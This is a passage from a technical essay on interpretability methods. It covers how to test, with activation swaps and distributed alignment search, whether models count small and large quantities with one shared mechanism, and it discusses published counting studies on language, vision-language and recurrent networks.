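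In mixed lists, the first three items still gave the right number every time, but the sixth did so with a probability of only 0.26 and the ninth with 0.12. The commas in the same lists gave the running count throughout, with probabilities of 0.90 or more. From the second comma on, each one held the number of the item after it. A researcher who swapped only the items in mixed lists might see small counts transfer and large ones fail, and conclude that the model has two mechanisms, when in fact the count is just easier to find in the commas.

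Hasani and colleagues score a swap by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in the probability of the original one. Swapping the activations of the whole list between prompts with different counts scored 0.61 in Qwen2.5 and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-VL. Swapping those of the question, which came after the list, scored only 0.02 and 0.03, so the count was evidently in the list's activations.

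*Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* also tests erasing the list by setting its activations to zero, and its supplement gives the results for each count. In the text model, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.00 for one item and 0.07 for two, but by 0.98 for four and 0.99 for nine. Without the list, the model may default to a low number, which would be right for the shortest lists. In the image model the pattern was reversed, with a drop of 0.95 for one shape and 0.45 for nine, perhaps because the model gave the right answer a lower probability for larger counts to begin with. Erasing activations is therefore a poor way to compare ranges, since the size of the effect depends on what the model outputs without the information.

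Hasani and colleagues also tested whether the running count continues from a copied value, by copying the activations of the last two items of one list over those of the first two items of another. With five items in the source and six in the base, a continuing count would reach 5 + 6 − 2 = 9. Across many such pairs, this prediction scored 0.90 in Qwen2.5 when the question came before the list, but only 0.16 when it came after. The model apparently computes the count at each item from the count just before it, at least when it has already read the question, so a test that swaps activations within the list should put the question first.

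The answer also depends heavily on the commas. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's activation with that of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by an average of 0.75 for same-fruit lists and 0.97 for mixed ones. According to the supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the drop for same-fruit lists grew from 0.26 with three items to 1.00 with six. The replacement alters only one comma in a list of three but four in a list of six, so the larger drop may not mean that larger counts rely more on commas.

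Adding or removing commas at random is a bad way to separate them from the count. Repeating some of the commas cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on same-fruit lists from 92% to between 8% and 17%. With no commas, Qwen2.5 was at least 97% accurate, but Llama 3's accuracy fell to 25% or less.

### Effects of layer and direction

Swapping activations at the same layer for both ranges can create a false difference between them. To see when each count appears, Hasani and colleagues copied activations into CountScope only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the rest. The counts from 1 to 9 became readable roughly in order, between about layer 5 and layer 16 of 28. If larger counts continue the pattern, counts up to 8 might appear by layer 15 and counts up to 16 only by layer 20. In that case, at layer 15, replacing the activations for 5 with those for 3 would change the answer to 3, but replacing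 the activations for 14 with those for 12 would leave the answer at 14. At layer 20, both swaps might work along the same directions.

*Getting to the Point* found a similar delay in images. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, replacing the image's activations stopped affecting the answer between layers 18 and 22, depending on the count. When the researchers instead trained the model to point to each object before counting, the effect stopped at about the same layer for every count. The delay therefore seems to come from how the model counts rather than from the size of the number.

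The direction of a swap can also matter. Hasani and colleagues swapped the activation of the last item between lists of different lengths. The answer tended to move to the source's count when the source list was longer than the base list, but to fall by only one when it was shorter. They suggest that the model reports the largest running count in the list. For example, if a swap puts a 3 in the last of eight items, the seventh still holds a 7, so the model would answer 7.

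The table extends this idea to larger counts, which they did not test, and compares it with a model that only reads the last item.

| Last item swapped | Model reads the last item | Model reports the largest count |
|---|---|---|
| 3 into 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 into 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 into 14 | 12 | 13 |
| 14 into 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 into 14 | 3 | 13 |
| 14 into 3 | 14 | 14 |

A model with one shared count could therefore fail every downward swap in this table. The 13 in the fifth row is also ambiguous, because swapping a subspace that holds only the last digit would give the same result. Swapping the activation from 5 into the run on 14 would distinguish the two explanations, since the last-digit explanation predicts 15 and the largest-count explanation still predicts 13.

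The evidence for the largest-count rule is moderate. When the question came first, the rule's predictions for Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 when the source was larger and 0.25 when it was smaller. Swapping the last two items instead of one raised these scores to 0.80 and 0.49.

The asymmetry doesn't always run this way. One experiment in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* copied the activations of a list's last twelve items into another list and then added more items. Gemma-4-26b continued exactly from the copied count in all nine cases where that count was no larger than the receiving list's own, and in none of the other eleven. It's hard to predict which direction will work, so the researcher should use equal numbers of upward and downward swaps in each range and score them separately. Swapping at every item position, or at a later position where only the total remains, should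 also reduce the problem of leftover counts.

### A readable count may have no effect

Swapping activations wherever a probe decodes the count best can target the wrong place, although fitting a probe at every layer and position would be a quicker way to choose. Huang and Chang (2025) show why in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes each patch as a token, to count one to ten black squares and rectangles. An additional token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the network produces its answer from this token. The training set was balanced across counts, and the network reached 100% accuracy.

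In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied one object's activation from an image with two objects to the same object in an image where it was alone. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes could decode the total from the object patches only poorly in those layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate on those patches, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer. Probes could decode the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

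The network may still be updating the CLS token in the middle layers and so overwrite a copied count. In the object patches, the count may remain readable after the network has finished using it. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation but call it preliminary. They checked 20 pairs of images, and copying often had only part of the expected effect when the counts were larger. For example, copying one object from a three-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

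Language models show the same mismatch. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) studied how a model ends a sentence at a requested length. Swapping activations at the token that names the unit of length changed the output when done between about layers 4 and 18, but not in later layers, so any length information still there in those layers has no effect. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, probes could read the count at the final position at every depth tested, but the edits there had little effect.

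### Sweeping layers and positions in each range

It is more reliable to find the place by swapping. At each layer, the researcher copies the complete activations of one group of positions at a time, such as the items, the commas, the last item, the question or the final token, and measures the share of answers that change to the predicted number. Before learning any subspace, the researcher does this separately for small and large pairs to map where a swap can affect each range.

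*Counting Circuits* ran a sweep of this kind on 100 pairs of images that had the same layout but different numbers of dots. The image tokens controlled the answer up to about layer 15. Control then moved to the last token of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. These results combine all the counts, but comparing ranges requires separate results for each count, which *Getting to the Point* reports for its sweep.

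The sweep should cover every layer, because swaps can have an effect in only a few of them. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, three of the six models responded to shifts at the item positions, each at only one or two of the four depths tested. The other three may use the count at layers between those depths. For a model with 32 layers, five groups of positions and 112 pairs in each of the two ranges, a full sweep takes 35,840 short runs.

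The test is fair only where swapping complete activations works well in both ranges. If swaps work for small counts only at layers 10–14 and for large counts only at layers 17–20, no single layer is suitable.

The last layers are unsuitable even if both ranges score well there, because a swap may transfer only the printed word. Also running the sweep on the number-repeating control shows where those layers begin. In llama-3.3-70b, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* found that swaps at the final position transferred both counted and copied answers starting at layer 68 of 80. In gpt-oss-120b, counted answers transferred starting at layer 20, but copied ones only starting at layer 27. The layers in between are promising because the total has reached the final position there, but the model has probably not yet turned it into a word.

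Choosing the best cell from two large maps favours places that scored well by luck. The researcher should therefore write down a selection rule beforehand, apply it to one set of pairs, and run the test on new pairs. For its experiment with copied items, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* took the options that reached 80% on a first set of pairs, chose the one with the fewest items and then the fewest layers, and kept that choice fixed for the new pairs. A similar rule for two ranges would be to take the earliest layer at which both reach 80%.

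## Learning the subspace and scoring transfer between ranges

After the sweep, the researcher has a layer and position where swapping complete activations works in both ranges. The researcher then searches for the subspace of the activation that holds the count, once using pairs of small counts, once using pairs of large counts and once using a mixture of the two. Each learned subspace is tested in both ranges. In the invented examples below, small counts run from 1 to 4 and large counts from 5 to 8, so every count is a single digit.

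### Training the directions

Each training example for DAS consists of a base input, a source input and the answer the hypothesised algorithm predicts for the swap. In the earlier task that adds a number K to the count, swapping a subspace that also carried K would produce the source's answer instead of the predicted one, so training pushes K out of the subspace. In plain counting, the predicted answer is always the source's answer, so training can't separate the count from the number the model is about to print.

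Most pairs should require the answer to change, because a subspace with no effect will look correct whenever the answer stays the same. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for locating variables in language models and found that DAS did best overall. One of their tasks is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether the ones column carries a 1 into the tens column. Swapping the carry between random problems should change the answer only half the time, so a subspace with no effect would still be right half the time. Pairs with equal counts cause the same problem and are simplest to leave out.

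The search starts from a random R. For each batch of pairs, it swaps the k coordinates and then adjusts R slightly to bring the network's answers closer to the predicted ones. In Juan and colleagues' arithmetic setup, the search adjusted 84,480 numbers (22 directions with 3,840 entries each) and left the model's roughly 12 billion weights unchanged.

The error that the search reduces, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. It is 1.39 when that probability is 0.25 and 0.11 when it is 0.90. If the answer has several tokens, their losses add up:

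loss = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | base input, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, h′)

Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the predicted answer and h′ is the activation after the swap. Each token's probability is computed given the correct earlier tokens. IIA, at least as Juan and colleagues measure it, is stricter because the model has to write the whole number itself, and one wrong digit makes the swap a failure. A subspace can therefore have a fairly low loss and still score badly on IIA.

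Each adjustment has to keep the columns of R perpendicular and of length 1. Otherwise, the search could succeed by exaggerating the difference between source and base instead of swapping in the source's value. If a column had length 1.1, the swap would move the activation along that column by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the difference. A direction that held only part of the count could then still change the answer to the predicted number. Standard software enforces the constraint automatically.

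Learning the subspace takes little compute compared with training a network. Steele and colleagues used about 150 steps with 16 examples each, while Wu and colleagues went through 20,000 examples three times. The amount of training should be the same for both ranges, because a large-range subspace that had less training would have a lower native score, which would make the small-range subspace look better than it is.

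### Choosing how many directions to swap

Ordinary DAS requires the researcher to fix k in advance, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the manual search for it. Steele and colleagues tried several values of k for the subspace that selects which colour a model reports. One learned direction switched the answer 88% of the time, two 97%, and four 100%. Juan and colleagues tested 16, 22 and 32 directions and chose 22, the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the 32-direction score in all their conditions.

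The best-scoring subspace can also be the largest one tried. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers and answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They tried subspaces of up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. The largest usually scored best, so a wider search might have found a higher score.

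A large k makes a transfer test less informative, though. If k equals the full dimension of the activation, every learned subspace is the whole space, and each swap replaces the entire activation. Even when k is much smaller, an R_small with more dimensions than necessary may include directions needed only for large counts. The researcher should therefore use the smallest k that works well in both ranges, and check whether the transfer score stays similar at neighbouring values of k.

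Wu and colleagues' extension, boundless DAS, learns k during training. It rotates the whole activation, puts the rotated directions in a fixed order and learns a boundary b. Directions before the boundary come from the source and those after it from the base. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so at first the swap is only partial. In simplified form, for one variable, the share of direction i that comes from the source is

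Mᵢ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b − i)/β))

The temperature β controls how gradual the boundary is. Wu and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 during training. With b = 10, at first direction 5 takes 52% of its value from the source and direction 15 takes 48%, so the boundary hardly exists. By the end, the shares are 100% and 0%. For testing, they rounded every share to 0 or 1. In Alpaca, each variable the method located took up 5–10% of the activation, or roughly 200 to 400 directions.

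*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a related method that assigns each rotated direction either to one of several variables or to a group that the swap leaves unchanged. Both methods avoid a long search, but they may produce different sizes for the two ranges. If R_small had 40 directions and R_large had 90, a difference in their scores could come from size alone. One solution is to use boundless DAS to estimate a rough size, then train ordinary DAS with the same k in each range.

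### Random starts and new test pairs

The search for a subspace can get stuck in a mediocre solution that no small adjustment improves, so researchers repeat it from different random starts. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report the best of three runs. Reporting the best run is reasonable for showing that a variable exists, but comparing the best native subspace with an average transferred one would make transfer look worse than it is. Juan and colleagues train three subspaces per condition and average over all nine combinations of transferred and native subspaces. For one pair of conditions, the normalised score varied from about 0.25 to 0.36 across the nine combinations, so a single run could have been misleading.

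Testing requires inputs that were not used in the search. Geiger and colleagues reported IIA on their training data, whereas *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) scores new swaps. Juan and colleagues divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets (70%, 15% and 15%) before pairing them. Splitting the pairs instead could leave the same prompt in both the training and test sets. The validation set is for choosing k and deciding when to stop, so the test set affects neither choice.

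New prompts will normally repeat number pairs from training, because a range of four counts has only 12 ordered pairs of different numbers and training usually includes them all. A useful extra check is to learn a subspace on 1, 2 and 3 and test it on pairs that include 4. If it fails there, its failure on 5 to 8 is no evidence of a boundary between 4 and 5, because the subspace did not generalise within the small range either.

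### The transfer matrix

The results fit in a matrix with one row for each subspace and one column for each test range. Every entry uses pairs from within a single range, as in the subspace reuse test. These scores are invented, and each assumes 1,000 test pairs and the same k:

| Subspace | IIA on small counts | IIA on large counts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned on small counts | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Learned on large counts | 0.86 | 0.80 |
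| Learned on both | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Comparing scores within a column is fair because the test pairs are the same. In the first row, the small-range subspace scores less than half as high on large counts as on small ones, but part of that drop comes from large counts being harder to control. Even the subspace learned on large counts reaches only 0.80 on them.

Normalised recovery, τ, puts this comparison on a common scale. The formula comes from Juan and colleagues' study of arithmetic in text and images, where native scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.86:

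τ = (IIA transferred − IIA random) ÷ (IIA native − IIA random)

For the small-range subspace on large counts, τ = (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50. For the large-range subspace on small counts, τ = (0.86 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90. A score below 0 would mean the transferred subspace did worse than a random one. A score above 1 would mean it did better than the native one, which usually suggests that the native search got stuck and needs more seeds or more training.

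The random subspace must be a strong baseline. If each activation has 3,840 dimensions, 22 random directions contain on average only 0.6% of the squared difference between source and base, so swapping them does almost nothing. Juan and colleagues therefore draw the random subspace from the principal components of the test activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most. If 200 components covered nearly all the variation, 22 random directions within their span would contain about 11% of it. Tests on large counts should use components computed from large-count activations, since activations for small and large counts may vary along different directions.

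One random draw is not enough for a reliable baseline. In a related experiment, Steele and colleagues added random directions of equal length to a model's activations at one layer, and the rate at which the answer switched ranged from 2% to 57% across three draws. Averaging over 20 or more draws gives a steadier baseline.

The two values of τ in the example differ a lot, which their average of 0.70 would hide. One explanation is that small counts use only some of the directions that large counts use, so training on small counts misses the rest. Another is that the two ranges have partly separate mechanisms. The matrix doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the subspace learned from large counts is nearly sufficient for both ranges, while the one learned from small counts is not.

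### How precise the score is

With n test pairs, the standard error of an IIA of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 0.45 and 1,000 pairs this is 0.016, so the 95% margin is about ±0.03. The error in τ is larger, because the random and native scores are uncertain too. If the three scores have independent errors, the standard error is

SE(τ) = √(SE(transferred)² + τ² SE(native)² + (1 − τ)² SE(random)²) ÷ (IIA native − IIA random)

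This gives τ = 0.50 ± 0.05 on large counts and 0.90 ± 0.03 on small counts, so sampling error can't explain the difference. With 128 test pairs, the number Juan and colleagues used for answers the model writes out in full, the margin on large counts would be ±0.14.

These margins assume that the pairs are independent. If the same prompts appear in many pairs, resampling whole prompts and recomputing τ each time gives better margins. The margins also don't include differences between seeds, which the researcher has to report separately.

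τ becomes imprecise when its denominator, the native score minus the random score, is small. If the native score were only 0.15, the random score 0.10 and the transferred score 0.125, τ would again be 0.50, but with a margin of ±0.50, so the result would be compatible with both no transfer and complete transfer.

### When there is no native ceiling

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reached roughly this outcome when looking for the carry in multi-digit addition in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. One version had only the first stage of post-training, which uses example answers, and the other had all of it, including reinforcement learning.

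Dalton paired four-digit problems so that the carry into the tens or hundreds column was 0 in one problem and 1 in the other. He chose pairs where swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. He trained boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs, used 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test, and tried four layers, two positions and three seeds.

On the final test, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases (1.6%) for the first version and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the second. Each learned subspace took up just over half of the 4,096 dimensions, so the low scores were not due to the subspaces being too small. They were not due to overfitting to the tuning pairs either, because the scores on those pairs were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%.

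Probes could at least partly read the carry in the same models. At the last token of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. But copying complete activations at eight neighbouring tokens never produced the full predicted answer in 64 further pairs. Dalton lists several possible reasons, including that the carry is spread over many tokens or layers, that it is encoded non-linearly, that the location was poorly chosen, or that the model doesn't use carries the way the algorithm assumes.

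To find out whether these models use the same carry variable in the tens and hundreds columns, someone could learn a subspace on one column and test it on the other. But a low score would show nothing, because there is no native score to compare it with. Similarly, if R_large barely works on large counts, the researcher can't test transfer to them and should not report τ.

Mueller and colleagues had similar trouble with the carry in two-digit addition. DAS reached an IIA of at most 35% in Gemma-2, which they consider chance, and 65% in Llama-3.1. They suspect the difference arises because only Llama-3.1 stores a multi-digit number as a single token. A transfer test might be possible in Llama-3.1, but it would need many pairs because the gap above chance is so small.

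### A well-controlled transfer score

Steele and colleagues' July 2026 study of mental spaces gives an example of a usable score. Their texts give objects a second colour in the paintings mentioned earlier and in other contexts, such as a belief, a hypothetical case or the past. They learned an eight-dimensional subspace that switches the reported colour for one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others.

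In all three models, swapping the native subspace switched the answer every time, which set the ceiling at 100%. Random subspaces of the same size switched it 28–38% of the time. The transferred subspaces scored between 0.79 and 0.92 before normalisation. After normalisation to a scale like that of τ, the transfer index was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The criterion for a shared mechanism, set in advance, was an index of 0.7 or more.

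The average index passes the 0.7 threshold in all three models, but only narrowly in Qwen and Falcon. Across three seeds, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 in Qwen and from 0.66 to 0.74 in Falcon, so either model could pass or fail depending on the seed. The averages also don't show that subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well to other contexts in every model. It seems fair to conclude that the contexts share most of the mechanism, but 0.7 shouldn't be treated as a natural dividing line.

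The result doesn't depend much on the size of the subspace. Reducing it from eight directions to four changed the index by at most 0.06. With two directions, the index fell by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, but didn't fall in Falcon. If the transfer were due to a large subspace, four directions should have done clearly worse than eight.

Transfer between number ranges is harder to interpret. Steele and colleagues could use the same four colours in every context, but small and large counts have no values in common. A low τ between ranges could therefore come from the difference in numbers or from a change of mechanism.

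Wu and colleagues came closer to comparing number ranges when they asked Alpaca whether a price lay between two bounds. They learned a subspace for "the price is above the lower bound" using a bracket of $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on a bracket of $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first bracket and 0.95 on the second, about as high as Alpaca's accuracy on each. Alpaca evidently stores the result of this yes-or-no comparison in the same place for both brackets, but it could still represent the prices themselves differently in each.

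### What the pooled subspace adds

In the invented matrix, the subspace learned on both ranges scores 0.94 on small counts and 0.78 on large ones, almost as high as the scores of the two native subspaces. One subspace can therefore control both ranges, even though the search on small counts didn't find it. On its own, this is weak evidence for a shared variable, because a large enough subspace could contain one set of directions for small counts and another for large ones.

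The useful comparison is between the number of directions that the pooled subspace needs and the number that each range needs alone. If two subspaces have some directions in common, the smallest subspace that contains both has k_small + k_large minus the number in common. This can be rearranged to give

shared directions ≈ k_small + k_large − k_pooled

Suppose each range needs three directions. If the pooled subspace also needs three, the ranges share all three. If it needs four, they share two, and if it needs six, they share none.

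To find k for each search, the researcher trains subspaces of increasing size and takes the smallest that reaches, say, 90% of the best native score. The pooled subspace has to reach this threshold in each range separately, since a high average could come from small counts alone. Both numbers in each of its training pairs should also come from the same range. A pair such as 3 and 7 might require an extra direction to encode which range applies, which would inflate k_pooled.

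The estimate can be too high if a network gives every count its own direction. Three directions are then enough for 1 to 4 and three for 5 to 8, but both ranges together need six, even though the network treats the step from 4 to 5 like any other. Repeating the comparison with odd and even counts would reveal this, because they would also need three directions each and six together. If the network instead had one mechanism for small counts and another for large ones, the odd counts would already involve both mechanisms, so adding the even counts should require few or no extra directions.

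The estimate can also be too low. In the rotated copy described earlier, the network writes small counts along u and large counts along a perpendicular direction v, and the readout adds the two coordinates. The diagonal halfway between u and v controls both ranges, so the pooled subspace can have one dimension when it should have two, one for each range. Swapping 2 into 4 along the diagonal turns (4, 0) into (3, −1), and swapping 6 into 8 turns (0, 8) into (−1, 7). The coordinates add up to 2 and 6, as predicted.

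A search on small counts alone could also find this diagonal and transfer perfectly, whereas the earlier predictions for the rotated copy assumed that the search finds u. If some seeds give a τ near 0 and others a τ near 1, this may be the reason. The diagonal would not work with a readout that first checks the range and then uses only one coordinate. A pooled subspace about as large as the two single-range subspaces combined is therefore fairly good evidence of separate directions, provided the odd-and-even check shows no similar increase. A pooled subspace no larger than either of them is weaker evidence of a shared variable.

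Feucht and colleagues learned one subspace for the result of plain addition and another for the result of month questions, then combined them without retraining and swapped the activations within the combined subspace. When they copied activations from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to print 14, the sum of 6 and August's position in the year. It printed the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100 as correct. This shows that the addition task can use a sum that the model computed from months. The experiment doesn't measure how many directions the two tasks share, because the combined subspace includes the directions for both.

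## A worked case: recurrent networks trained to match quantities up to twenty

The closest published study to a cross-range test is by Grant and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks to match quantities of up to twenty. They learned a single subspace for the count from all the numbers, then compared how well swaps worked for different numbers. Most swaps worked, but success fell gradually as the counts grew larger and further apart.

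### The matching task

In each trial, the network receives 1 to 20 object tokens and then a trigger token. It must then produce one response token for each object, followed by an end token. One response too many or too few makes the whole trial wrong. Psychologists have used the same kind of task with people whose language lacks number words. The task is suitable for comparing ranges because the network never outputs a numeral, so the change from one digit to two can't affect the result.

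In the multi-object version, the objects use three token types and the responses use a separate one. In the same-object version, the objects and responses share a single token type, so only the trigger separates them.

Training left out totals of 4, 9, 14 and 17. The networks still passed through a running count of 4 on the way to 5, but they never had to stop there. They were at least 99% accurate when tested on all twenty totals, so they had not simply memorised a response to each one.

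Most of the networks were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and carry a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Grant and colleagues used two common designs, GRUs and LSTMs, which update this state by different rules. The main networks had 128-dimensional states. Anything a recurrent network retains about earlier tokens has to be in the state, so researchers don't need to search for the token position that holds the count.

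### One counter or two

A program could solve the task with one counter that goes up for each object and down for each response, stopping at zero. Another program could keep two tallies, one of objects and one of responses, and stop when they are equal. Both programs also need a phase variable that records whether the trigger has appeared.

The two programs predict different results for a swap. Suppose the network has received 6 objects and given 2 responses in the base, and has received 9 objects and given 4 responses in the source. The single counter stands at 4 in the base and 5 in the source, so after swapping it, the network should give 5 more responses. After swapping the tally of objects instead, it should give 9 − 2 = 7 more.

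For DAS, Grant and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of sequences, picked a random point in each and swapped part of the hidden state. They tested on 1,000 new swaps and counted a swap as successful only if every later response token and the end token were correct.

Many of these swaps come before the trigger. If the base has shown 2 objects and the source 5, the swap should set the base's count to 5. Three more objects then bring it to 8, and the network should give 8 responses. The network has to keep counting from the swapped value, so copying the final answer isn't enough, as it would be in plain counting.

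In the multi-object task, the single counter had an IIA of 0.95 in GRUs and 0.99 in LSTMs, while the separate tallies had IIAs between 0.42 and 0.54. The recurrent networks therefore behave much more like the program with one counter, at least when DAS uses rotations.

Swapping individual neurons was far less successful. In a smaller LSTM with a 20-dimensional state, two neurons followed the count closely, but swapping both gave an IIA of 0.399. The errors followed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. In the same network, swapping one learned direction gave 0.83, using the more flexible kind of map described below.

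Grant and colleagues also followed GRUs during training. IIA and task accuracy began to rise at about the same time and levelled off together. If the networks had first learned separate rules for separate totals and merged them later, IIA should have lagged behind accuracy. But these curves combine all the counts, so a late merger affecting only large counts could be hard to see. In an earlier workshop paper, *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks That Count*, Grant (2024) reported that the number code can keep changing after a network solves the task consistently.

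### When a rotation can't isolate the count

The same-object task is the one in which rotations found no clean count in GRUs, although the networks solved it. Allowing any invertible linear map raised the scores sharply:

| Variable swapped | GRU, rotation | GRU, linear map | LSTM, rotation | LSTM, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single counter | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Tally of objects | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
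| Tally of responses | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A likely reason is that rotations require the directions for the count and the phase to be at right angles, and the network's own directions are not. Suppose a two-neuron state holds the count along (1, 0) and the phase along (0.6, 0.8), with a phase value of 0 before the trigger and 5 after it. A base with a count of 3 before the trigger has the state (3, 0). A source with a count of 7 after the trigger has the state (10, 4).

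Swapping along (1, 0) gives (10, 0), a count of 10 instead of 7. Swapping along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the phase direction, gives (5.56, −1.92), which has the right count but shifts the phase from 0 to −2.4. A linear map can measure the count along one direction and change it along another. It correctly measures the two states' counts as 3 and 7, then adds the difference of 4 along (1, 0), giving (7, 0) and leaving the phase unchanged.

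The same-object task may make this kind of overlap more likely, because the same token has to raise the count before the trigger and lower it afterwards. But it doesn't require the overlap, since rotations worked well in LSTMs.

The added flexibility makes it harder to tell the programs apart, because the linear map fits the two tallies almost as well as the single counter. A linear map can compute the counter by subtracting one tally from the other, but it can't recover both tallies from the counter alone. In the earlier example, a network that stored only a 4 and a 5 couldn't produce the 7 responses that the two-tally program predicts.

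The high scores therefore suggest that the hidden state also contains some record of the separate tallies, but they don't show whether the network normally uses it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) relays a warning that a linear map can score higher than the network's own accuracy and may partly learn the task itself. As a reference point, the paper swaps the whole state, which involves no learning.

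Linear maps don't fit every program well, though. Grant and colleagues tried one in which the responses always add up to 20. After five objects, each response adds 20 ÷ 5 = 4, and the program stops when the total reaches 20. Linear maps fitted this program better than rotations did, but clearly less well than they fitted the single-counter program. The step size depends on dividing by the count, which a linear map can't do.

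If a network kept small and large counts in separate variables, a linear map could still add them and swap the sum, even if the two directions were not at right angles. A range test should therefore start with rotations, in a network where rotations work well, such as the multi-object GRU.

### Transformers that recount at every step

Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on the task, which store no running count that a swap could change. The researchers replaced the whole activation after the first layer at a response token with one from another sequence. The network carried on as before in 96.4% of cases, whereas a stored count should have made it continue from the other sequence's count. When they used DAS to look for a counter at this point, IIA was only 0.11 to 0.13.

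A transformer can recompute the count at every step because it has access to all the earlier tokens. In the simplest version, each object contributes +1 and each response −1, and the network stops when the sum is zero. Grant and colleagues tested this account by adding and removing single contributions inside one-layer transformers that had no information about token positions. The stopping point moved as predicted every time.

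They also proved that a transformer needs at least *t* layers to carry a count through *t* successive updates, because each update needs the previous token's count, which must be computed one layer earlier. Two layers are therefore far too few for a running count of twenty. Language models with dozens of layers could carry a count through more updates, and Hasani and colleagues found a running count in Qwen2.5 that continued from a copied value.

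The two-layer transformers therefore have no native ceiling in either range. Swapping the +1 and −1 contributions works better (IIA of 0.80 to 0.98). But an object contributes +1 whether it is the third or the eighteenth, so those swaps can't show whether the network handles small and large totals differently.

Even this single mechanism could become less reliable for long sequences. Attention, the operation that collects information from earlier tokens, takes a weighted average rather than a sum. If the weights are equal and we ignore the start and trigger tokens, the signal for one remaining response is 1/5, or 0.2, after 3 objects and 2 responses, but only 1/35, or about 0.03, after 18 objects and 17 responses. "One left" would therefore be harder to distinguish from "none left" at large numbers, even if the mechanism stayed the same.

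### A gradual decline with size and distance

The result most relevant to a cross-range test comes from the multi-object GRUs, for which Grant and colleagues plotted IIA for each combination of base and source counts. IIA declined fairly smoothly as the counts grew and as the gap between them widened. Grant and colleagues call such variables graded, meaning that they work much like a number stored in a computer program, but swapping them is less reliable for some values than for others.

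If the network switched variables sharply between 8 and 9, swaps between 7 and 8 should work while many swaps between 8 and 9 fail, even though the gap is 1 in both cases. A single variable that the swap transfers incompletely should instead produce a smooth decline in success as the gap widens, because rounding hides the shortfall for narrow gaps but not for wide ones.

Network size also affects the decline. GRUs with larger hidden states had higher IIAs, and the smallest had the most graded counts. Grant and colleagues speculate that a larger state makes it easier to keep variables at right angles. If so, the decline would partly reflect hidden states that are too small.

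Some of the difference in success rates between small and large counts may also come from the scoring. A count of 3 requires four correct tokens in a row, including the end token, while a count of 18 requires nineteen. If each token were correct 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, the success rate would be 98% for a count of 3 and 91% for 18.

The test conditions could add to this effect. When the swap came before the trigger, the base then received 1, 4 or 12 more objects. Grant and colleagues capped the count at twenty in the DAS training data, but they don't mention a cap for this test. Without one, a swapped count of 15 followed by 12 more objects would require 27 responses, more than the network ever gave in training.

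Small counts were also much more common than large ones. During training, a running count of 3 came up about five times as often as a count of 18. In the DAS swaps, the ratio was about fifteen to one, because a random point in a short sequence always has a low count. Grant and colleagues note both imbalances and suggest that the one in training may help explain the decline, but did not test this.

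### What the overall scores imply about two ranges

The sampling rule also makes the overall IIA a poor measure of how the network handles large numbers. If each point in a sequence is equally likely to be sampled, the running count is above ten at only about 15% of points. Both counts in a pair are then above ten in about 2% of swaps, or roughly 220 of the 10,000 used for training. Even if every such swap in the test set failed, the overall IIA would drop by only about two percentage points.

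The same calculation gives stronger evidence about swaps across the middle of the range. About a quarter of all pairs have one count above ten and the other at ten or below. With a linear map and just one dimension, the multi-object GRUs still reached an IIA of 0.94, so about 6% of swaps failed. Even if every failure was a swap across ten, more than three-quarters of the swaps across ten must have worked.

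This is fairly good evidence that small and large counts share a scale. It doesn't rule out two variables that the network adds together, since a linear map trained on both ranges could swap their sum. The score from rotations is less informative because those subspaces had 16 or 64 dimensions, which is large enough to hold two separate mechanisms. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant found that as few as four dimensions could hold everything that affects behaviour in multi-object GRUs.

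### A rerun with separate ranges

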